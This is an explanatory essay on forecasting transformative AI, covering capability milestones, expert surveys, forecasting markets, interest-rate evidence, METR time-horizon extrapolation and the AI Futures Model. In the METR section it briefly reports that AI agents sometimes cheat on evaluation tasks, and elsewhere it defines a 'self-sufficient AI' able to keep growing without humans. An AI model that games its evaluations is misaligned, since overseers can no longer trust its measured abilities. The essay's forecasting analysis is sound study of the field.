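# Timelines for transformative AI: judging forecasts for energy, space and military power to 2050

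## What the forecasts claim and what they assume

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, usually with the probability spread over many years. Some forecasters also predict how such AI will change the physical world by the middle of the century, including how much energy people will produce, what they will build in space and which states will hold military power. These predictions are harder to judge than arrival dates because each one depends on several other predictions.

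Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has made one of the boldest. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her view that a vast population of superhuman AI agents will, a year or two into its work, likely develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". (Molecular nanotechnology would build things with molecular precision.)

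MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably compress a century of new technology into under ten years. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the last century, starting in 1925, happening ten times as fast. People would first walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

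*Beyond Tomorrow*, from the consulting firm BCG (Lang, Iny and colleagues, 2026), describes four much tamer possible worlds of 2050. In AI Abundance, the world economy grows by 5.0% a year, a little above the best 25-year stretch on record (4.8%), and more than triples. General-purpose robots arrive in 2041, and the low-carbon share of electricity rises from 41% to 85%. The BCG team say their scenarios are "not forecasts", and they set aside a runaway "Singularity" as a shock that is not very likely.

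### The chain behind them

A claim that AI will remake energy, space or war by 2050 usually needs five things to happen:

1. AI of a stated ability arrives by some date.
2. That AI takes over AI research, so that AI improves faster.
3. AI learns to do physical work through robots and other machines: mining, building, running factories.
4. Machines make more machines, and industrial output grows fast.
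5. One domain, such as energy supply, changes by a stated amount.

In the sentence about spacecraft, Cotra assumes the first link, states the second and skips to the fifth, without saying who would mine the metal or build the shipyard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts that automated AI research could make AI much better very quickly, but objects that almost nobody has worked out how hard the particular technologies are to develop once the AI exists.

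In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said she expected AI to beat every human expert at remote computer work in the early 2030s. She thought that within perhaps another year or two, such AI could control enough physical machinery to make its own chips and gather its own raw materials, though she was very uncertain how hard this would be. She saw a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of the hunter-gatherers.

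Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, gives a general argument for the last link. Running the whole supply chain for AI, from mines to power plants to chip factories, takes such a wide range of physical skills that AI able to do it better without people would also beat people at practically any measurable physical goal, including generating energy, launching things into space and blowing things up. The argument seems right about who would do the work best, but a forecast for 2050 also requires an estimate of how long the work would take.

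MacAskill and Moorhouse put most of their effort into the second link. They estimate that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year and that the stock of hardware for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI workers of a given ability can grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Suppose that in some year humans and AIs each contribute one unit of research effort. A year later, humans contribute about 1.05 units and AIs 25, so the total has grown from 2 to about 26.

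This assumes that 25 times as many AI researchers do 25 times as much research, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call reasonable but open to disagreement. They are less sure that AI progress would then drive further AI progress without more hardware. That would require each doubling of research effort to keep at least doubling software performance, and they put the chance of this at roughly even. They also expect slower progress wherever experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and high-energy physics. Reactors, rockets and missiles all need physical testing, so the "century in a decade" may fit these domains worse than it fits mathematics. It also covers only inventions, not the building of power stations and fleets, though they argue that an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth of physical output once machines can build more machines without human labour, would probably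 follow.

BCG's scenario is nearly the reverse. It has dates for the later links but almost nothing on the first two, with no threshold for the AI and no year in its chronology when AI takes over AI research. Better energy storage and near-lossless transmission, both developed with AI's help, reach the market in 2038, three years before the general-purpose robots, so energy can start to change through better materials, without the third link. The scenario has little on space or military power. None of its twenty metrics covers space. Defence spending rises only from 2.4% to 2.5% of output, but because the economy grows to 3.4 times its size, the amount spent grows to about three and a half times its starting level.

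A forecaster who expects little change can also spell out each step of the argument. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a scenario called Plateau, in which progress has flattened by late 2026. The scenario assumes that high-quality training data runs out, AI agents keep failing at long tasks, companies adopt AI slowly and investors lose interest. Progress sped up in 2026 instead, and because the scenario states its assumptions, readers can see that it has already failed at the first step.

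### Milestones of different difficulty

The first link is unclear unless the AI is clearly defined, and people now use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean different things. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a conference panel whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists expected it by 2030, but eight then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When Cotra pressed some of them, they said they meant a much milder form of AGI, which we more or less have already.

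Published definitions vary as well. Cotra quotes OpenAI's, which requires systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and that could include physical work such as plumbing and surgery. Wikipedia's covers virtually all cognitive tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse require performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. An AI could meet one of these definitions years before another.

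The milestones below are ordered roughly from easier to harder, except for the last, which is defined by an effect on society rather than an ability. The definition of the Automated Coder comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Milestone | Threshold | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Good judgement about which research to pursue |
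| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would choose it over a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI | Skill outside AI research |
| AGI | It can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost | Physical work, or beating the best experts |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | It is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Physical work |
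| Full automation | Machines can do all the cognitive and physical work that production needs | That anyone has yet put the machines to work everywhere |
| Transformative AI | Society changes at least as much as in the agricultural or industrial revolution | Any particular ability |

The probability a forecaster gives can depend heavily on the milestone chosen. In January 2026 Cotra published probabilities in Planned Obsolescence for three milestones being reached by the end of that year. She gave 10% to near-full automation of AI research, 5% to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and 2.5% to "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI with enough robots, mines and factories to keep growing its own population if every human died. The hardest milestone therefore got a quarter of the probability of the easiest for the same date. That comparison matters more here than the probabilities themselves, which are already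 dated. Ten months before the forecasts fell due, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) called the ones about software engineering much too conservative.

Even "AI automates AI research" can mean several different events, three of which Cotra's newsletter defines. At adequacy, AI working alone can make some progress, however slowly. At parity, removing the AIs would hurt research more than removing the humans. At supremacy, removing the humans would speed research up. She guessed that adequacy would come within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within a year after that. She warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for people with short timelines.

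Cognitive and physical milestones can also be confused. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Erdil's median of 2040 is for full automation, which is a different event from the one Kokotajlo's 2029 refers to, so the two dates can't be compared directly.

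### Reading the numbers

A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened, rather than a prediction that it will happen then. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks there is a better than even chance of it within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, has a median of 50 years, or around 2076. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening in the first 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance of never happening.

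Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about the third link. Lee can imagine AI becoming intelligent enough within a decade, but he doubts that robots will have the bodies they need, with hands that can grip without crushing and joints that last for years between repairs. He points to sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years ago and still aren't everywhere. Cotra answers that factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, perhaps tens of thousands, and that the main thing these robots lack is good enough AI.

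The most likely single year, or mode, can come well before the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took that year as the central estimate. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were somewhat later.

Quartiles show how wide a forecast is. A forecaster whose lower and upper quartiles are 2031 and 2045 gives transformative AI a one-in-four chance of arriving before 2031 and a one-in-four chance of arriving after 2045 or never. Two forecasters can share a median of 2036 and still give very different probabilities of arrival by 2050.

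A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Cotra's claim about spacecraft is conditional because it measures time from the arrival of the superhuman agents. To get a probability for 2050 from such a claim, we also need the probability of the condition. Suppose Top-Expert-Dominating AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, and some change in energy has a 50% chance of following by 2050 if it does and 5% if it does not. The change then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 32%. The lag is the time between the AI's arrival and the change. If the AI arrives in 2055, a change that depends on it will come after 2050, however short the lag.

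Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. If factories make 1,000 robots this year, 2,000 next year and 4,000 the year after, the doubling time is one year. Going from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million takes just over 13 doublings. Starting in 2026, that would take until around 2039 with a one-year doubling time and until after 2052 with a two-year doubling time. AI progress also has a doubling time, based on the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Small revisions to this doubling time matter. The AI Futures Project reported in 2026 that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of it from 5.5 months to 4, which raised the implied growth per year from about 4.5-fold to 8-fold.

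### Possible, likely, and scorable

Some of the most careful work on future technology doesn't predict dates. Exploratory engineering uses known physics to work out whether people could build a future technology and what it would need. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of rockets and calculated that liquid fuels could carry one into space while gunpowder could not. He was right, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later, but he could not have used the equation to predict whether it would take 20 years or 100. Epoch AI, which gives this example, acknowledges that it picked successes and says the method shows a plausible route to a technology given enough resources, not when the technology will exist.

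A proof that near-light-speed spacecraft are physically possible is weak evidence that anyone will fly one by 2050. Epoch AI wants people to add explicit assumptions about AI to this kind of work. For example, a study could assume a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts, and estimate how long they would need to build a given machine. That would be progress, because it would turn a claim about what is possible into a conditional forecast. It would still leave open whether the billion AIs will exist, and whether anyone will pay for the machine or permit it.

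Now take the claim that AI will transform energy by 2050. As it stands, almost any outcome would let its author declare victory. BCG's figure is an obvious repair: low-carbon sources will supply at least 85% of the world's electricity in 2050. Anyone could check that, but it would be a poor test of AI, because governments could get there with ordinary solar panels and a carbon treaty. A better version picks a threshold that ordinary growth would not reach:

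> In the calendar year 2050, the world will generate at least ten times as much electricity as it did in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency.

The threshold is a tenfold increase in annual electricity generation by 2050. That requires growth of 9.6% a year for 25 years, or doubling about every seven and a half years. In AI Abundance the economy grows only 3.4-fold, so electricity generation that grew at the same rate would fall far short of the threshold.

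The forecaster then gives a probability, or preferably two, one assuming that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives by 2040 and one assuming that it does not. If the two are equal, the forecaster thinks that whether such AI arrives by then makes no difference. The wording should also make clear whether power generated and used in orbit counts, since a forecaster who expects industry to move off the Earth could otherwise be right about energy and still lose the bet.

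## Reading surveys, panels and markets for an arrival date

A forecaster who needs the probability that advanced AI arrives by 2040 or 2050 usually starts with other people's estimates. Experts answer surveys, volunteers enter predictions on forecasting sites, and economists try to infer investors' expectations from bond prices. The resulting dates run from 2027 to the next century. Much of that spread arises because people are answering different questions, though they also disagree about AI.

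### The expert panel of spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AI every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts took part in the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters (people with top accuracy records in past forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the American public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, a long time for an opinion poll.

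The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to meet two criteria:

- It outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
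- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes the ability criterion demanding. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, engineers and accountants would still fail if it lagged in one obscure office job. The cost criterion is lenient because a system four times as expensive as a worker would pass, even though few employers would buy it.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median expert's central date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a central date of 2047. Their agreement with the experts is weaker evidence than their reputation suggests, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress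 the most.

It's easy to read these results as an even chance of AGI by 2050, and the Institute's own heading encourages this by giving "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". But the experts gave that date on the supposition that AGI arrives this century, and they put a 20% chance on it not doing so. To get the plain probability, multiply by 0.8:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Plain chance |
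|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the panel's answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 or 2058 if we draw a straight line between the two nearest dates. Saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 therefore puts their forecast seven or eight years too early.

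Even the corrected figures are approximate, because the median of a set of products can differ from the product of the medians. For example, three experts might put the chance of AGI this century at 100%, 80% and 50%, and the chance of it coming by 2050, if it comes at all, at 90%, 30% and 50% respectively. The medians of the two sets are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 90%, 24% and 25%, with a median of 25%. If their second answers were instead 50%, 90% and 30% respectively, the medians of the two sets would be the same, but the median overall chance would be 50%. An exact answer would require multiplying each expert's two numbers before taking the median.

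The question asked panellists for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which that happens, which may not be the year AGI arrives. Panellists might take a year or two to recognise AGI, and a system that a company kept for its own use would not count, because it would not be commercially available. An impressive product could also persuade a majority before AGI exists. An error of a year or two hardly matters for a forecast about 2050, but it would matter a great deal for one about 2030.

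In 2025 the Institute asked what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that a "rapid" scenario of AI progress best matched the world. The average answer was 23%, and the Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, though someone certain that 23 out of every 100 panellists would choose "rapid" would give no chance to a majority choosing it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) drew attention to the question's wording, and the Institute then corrected its report. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake because it asks for a probability.

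### What the panel expects AI to do to society

Panellists also forecast AI's effect on society by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by importance. Credit cards are at Level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Levels 9 and 10 together roughly match transformative AI, since the panel's descriptions put the Industrial Revolution at Level 9. Experts gave those two levels a combined 35%, and superforecasters gave them 31.5%.

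That is surprisingly high beside a chance of about 20% for AGI by 2039. Part of the gap is probably statistical, because the 35% is an average, which a minority of very high answers can pull up, and the 20% comes from medians. The events also differ. The printing press is at Level 9 too, and AI could plausibly matter as much as printing while still failing the AGI test in some occupations. Neither figure is quite the right one for the chain that leads to energy, space and military power, because both leave open whether AI can run a mine or a factory.

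Expectations of AI's impact have risen slightly since the first survey in the summer of 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both surveys, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Limiting the comparison to these people avoids mistaking a change in who answered for a change of mind. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Nearly three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% went up by more than a level and 11% came down by more than a level. The level each person thought most likely changed more visibly. The share of experts choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and superforecasters' most common choice moved up from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

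### Tasks and occupations

The best-known older survey shows why wording matters. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers who had recently published on AI when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still quotes that date alongside the newer panel.

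Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several colleagues, who ran the survey, also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the researchers surveyed gave only a 20% chance by 2079. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks.

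80,000 Hours offers two possible explanations. Respondents may have imagined that people would keep working in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines could do everything better, or they may not have thought very carefully. The first explanation is less likely because respondents were told in the questionnaire to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopted them.

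Another pair of answers from the same survey has the same problem. The median answers were a 25% chance of machines doing every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance of AI doing an AI researcher's job by 2033, even though that job is made up of tasks. As the three imaginary experts showed, medians can conflict even when each person is consistent, but I would be surprised if that explained gaps this large. My guess is that the researchers don't have firm views, and that "every task" makes them think of a general level of ability, while a named job makes them think of all the awkward things people in that job have to do.

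Wording doesn't always matter this much. When Grace and colleagues asked about the risk of an outcome as bad as human extinction, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on the form of the question. But the date for "every task" also moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. These medians aren't reliable to within a decade, and by now they mainly show what researchers thought in 2023.

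### Metaculus and its rules

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events and revise their forecasts as often as they like. In the second half of 2026, about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters had a median of 8 November 2030 for the first "general AI system", with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036. That is decades earlier than the expert panel's date, but the event is different. Under the question's rules, a single system must do four things:

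- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges who are trying to expose the machine talk to it and to humans;
- assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on a broad set of academic questions, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

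The question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system could do all this, or a majority vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. So it might resolve without anyone running the full test.

80,000 Hours thinks this definition is both too hard and too easy. A system could do most office work but fail to assemble the model car. It could also pass all four tests without being able to manage a long project or come up with a new scientific idea. The robotic test is useful for a forecast about industry, though assembling a model car is much simpler than running a steelworks.

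The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has also shifted. In 2020 it was about 50 years away. In February 2025 it was April 2030, a year later it was 2033, and then it returned to 2030. A "Metaculus date" quoted without the day it was read could therefore be off by three years in either direction.

An easier question on the site, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), has a median forecast of 3 September 2027. The system must pass a simpler Turing test and a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, score well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The rules limit how many past exams it may have trained on and how many hours of the game it may play. No company has much reason to build a single system within those limits,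 which may be why the question is still open. The forecast is very weak evidence of when AI will change an industry.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them. Metaculus forecasters are probably unusually interested in AI, as 80,000 Hours notes. When 33 superforecasters considered the harder definition in 2022, their median forecast was a 25% chance by 2048. The Metaculus crowd now gives a 25% chance by March 2028. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, so the 20-year gap reflects new evidence as well as different forecasters.

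AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects odds from Metaculus and from Manifold, a prediction market that runs mostly on play money. On 26 June 2026 it listed a 55% chance of AGI before 2030, 72% before 2035 and 83% before 2045. It also listed 80% before 2039 and 78% before 2040, which can't both be right, since anything that happens before 2039 also happens before 2040. The error is small, but traders with serious money at stake would normally remove it. The list doesn't define AGI, so its 55% can't be compared with the panel's 20% by 2039.

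### What interest rates can reveal

Bond markets involve far more money, and some economists think they contain evidence about AI timelines. *AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, argues that if investors expect transformative AI, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise well before it arrives. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. The paper found no such rise in rates and concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

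In the standard textbook model, the relationship for growth is:

> r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth at 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone knew that growth would jump to 20% a year in ten years, expected growth would average 14% over the next 30 years, and the 30-year real rate should be 15%. Actual rates have been far lower, with ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielding around 2% for much of 2024 and 2025.

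But few people claim to know that growth will jump, and the argument is much weaker against someone who thinks a jump is merely possible. In the same example, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth about $41 today if growth stays normal and about $1 if it jumps. If investors put a 20% chance on the jump, the bond is worth about $33, which corresponds to a rate of 3.7%. At a 50% chance, the rate is 5.2%. A 20% chance of explosive growth therefore adds only 0.7 points to the long-term rate, and government deficits or a change in central bank policy can easily add as much. Low rates are good evidence that investors don't regard explosive growth as nearly certain, but poor evidence against a 20% chance of it.

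Economists have tested two parts of the argument. Chow and his co-authors compared countries and found that long-term real rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth, as the theory requires. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors either lowered their growth expectations or came to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. That doesn't fit the expectation that each new model would persuade investors a boom was coming. But the study covers only a modest number of releases, and many other things move bond yields over several weeks.

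Critics of the argument also doubt that bond prices would reflect the right beliefs. A few well-informed investors can't easily correct the price of long-term government debt, because the market is huge and a bet against it may lose money for years before it pays. Workers who expect to lose wages to AI while others get richer also have good reason to save more, which pushes rates down. A rise in rates would be ambiguous too, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centres can raise rates even if investors expect nothing extraordinary from AI. For these reasons, a forecaster should check the current yield on long-term inflation-protected bonds but adjust a probability only slightly in response.

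### Before quoting a median

Five checks catch most of the mistakes described above, and a few others.

1. Find the full definition. Even the panel's 2026 results contain two. The main text asks for better performance than the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote refers to outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder.

2. Look for an "if". Sentinel, a forecasting group, has published a median of 2039 for AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. That date assumes no catastrophe and no slowdown, whether governments impose it or companies choose it. A forecaster who thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance can't use 2039 as a plain median.

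3. Check when people answered. The panel's survey closed on 11 May 2026, and by then one AI model had almost reached the time horizon that the median expert expected for the end of the year. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their expected date for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

4. Ask who refused and who left. Expert completions on the panel fell by 23% between the first and second surveys, then by 4%. At the start, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, against 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at top AI labs, against 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences and the results hardly changed. That is reassuring, but weights can't correct for a trait that nobody recorded,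 such as finding the whole subject silly.

5. Separate doubt from disagreement. When the panel's organisers report quartiles, they normally take the median of the experts' individual quartiles, which shows how unsure a typical expert is. For the share of US working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, this method gave a range of 9% to 28%. Pooling every expert's full forecast gave 7.3% to 34.6%. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation across the early questions. On new drugs, the most optimistic quarter expected AI-discovered ones to bring in most of the sales revenue in 2040, and the least optimistic quarter expected less than 10%. The range of 2039 to 2065 for AGI is therefore probably too narrow as a picture of what experts believe.

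## Extrapolating measured AI progress to an arrival date

Surveys and markets show what people believe about AI. A forecaster can also measure what AI systems do over time and extend the trend to estimate when they will reach the ability in question.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated an early and influential draft report that used biology to guess how much computation training transformative AI would take. One of her "biological anchors" was the computation a human brain performs by adulthood, about 10^24 operations. Another was all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors, about 10^41. She weighed these against several others, projected how fast hardware and algorithms would improve, and arrived at a median arrival date of about 2050. By 2022 she had moved it to about 2040. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research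 right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds. Not all forecasts have moved earlier, and the expert panel's central date is still 2050.

### How METR measures time horizons

Most current extrapolations use METR's time horizons instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has a set of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and for most tasks the average of their successful times (a geometric mean) becomes the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simple form:

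> P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%.

The time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is one ninety-ninth of it. An AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be at least 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes or less.

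A 40-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. It doesn't necessarily mean that the AI can replace an employee for a week. METR compares its tasks to work given to a new hire or freelancer who knows only what is in the instructions. The agents it tests do worse on messier tasks, and they also do worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

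Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure. They put the 50% horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. METR's latest update, published in November 2026, added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

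The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, that could still bias the doubling time.

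### From a horizon to a date

With a present horizon, a doubling time and a target, the date follows from one line:

> months to target = doubling time × log2(target ÷ present horizon)

In May 2026 the best 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. Reaching a target of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, would require a 645-fold increase, which is 9.3 doublings. That would take about 37 months, until June 2029, if each doubling takes four months, or about 65 months, until October 2031, if each takes seven.

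The newer figure for GPT-6 Astra gives earlier dates, but it is probably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline measure. Going from 40 hours to a work-year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months. The 50% horizon would get there in the summer of 2028. A new measurement that falls exactly on the old trend doesn't change the arrival date. For the 80% horizon, the best update is to keep the May starting point and use the faster doubling time, which moves the projected date from June 2029 to March 2029.

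An error in the doubling time matters most over this distance. Using a doubling time of seven months instead of four delays the date by 28 months. With a four-month doubling time, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon moves the date by only about five months, and raising the target from one work-year to three adds about six.

The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the AI reaches a horizon of 2,000 hours in 25 months instead of 37, and its horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, reaching 2,000 hours takes 57 months. A few years of noisy data can't easily rule out either pattern, though METR has so far found that a constant doubling time fits well.

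The target horizon is harder to justify than the growth rate. Nobody knows what horizon an AI needs before a company would replace its human engineers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon would need about five doublings to reach the current benchmark-based level, which would take 20 months if it doubled every four months, as the benchmark-based one does. Naam says that it grew much more slowly than that between June and October. This may be partly because employees give harder jobs to better AI, which would hold down its success rate even as it improved. Still, a forecaster who treats a 2,000-hour benchmark horizon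 as equal to a year of an employee's work is probably too optimistic.

### The AI Futures Model

A fixed doubling time also leaves out the second link in the chain, where AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project built its AI Futures Model to include it. The model, first released in December 2025, simulates the leading AI company in a loop:

1. The forecasters project the company's human workforce, its computing power for experiments and its computing power for training.
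2. AI coders add to the work of human ones. More coding labour allows more experiments, with diminishing returns because experiments also need chips.
3. Research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, determines how much progress each experiment brings.
4. That progress makes the software more efficient. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives "effective compute", so three times the hardware and four times the efficiency give 12 times the effective compute.
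5. With more effective compute, AI gets better at coding and gains research taste, which raises the output of steps 2 and 3 the next time round.

The Automated Coder arrives when effective compute passes a threshold. The Superhuman AI Researcher also needs excellent research taste, because a company with unlimited coders and a fixed number of chips can speed up much further only by choosing better experiments. The forecasters are unsure of nearly every number in the loop, so they give each one a range and run the simulation many times.

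At first they used METR's horizons to set the level for the Automated Coder. In their August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. They prefer uplift, and give a simple version in which uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028.

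The weak point is present uplift, which people measure in very different ways. METR (2026) ran experiments with software developers in late 2025 and found that AI cut task times by 18% for one group and 4% for another, with ranges that included no effect. Starting from the 4% figure, an uplift of about 1.04, would delay the Automated Coder to 2030. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. METR thinks its results are too low, because developers who expected a lot of help from AI were less willing to take part. Employees probably overestimate the uplift when they rate their own speed.

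The forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder have moved earlier at each revision:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | First version of the model |
| First quarter of 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster horizon growth; Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added |

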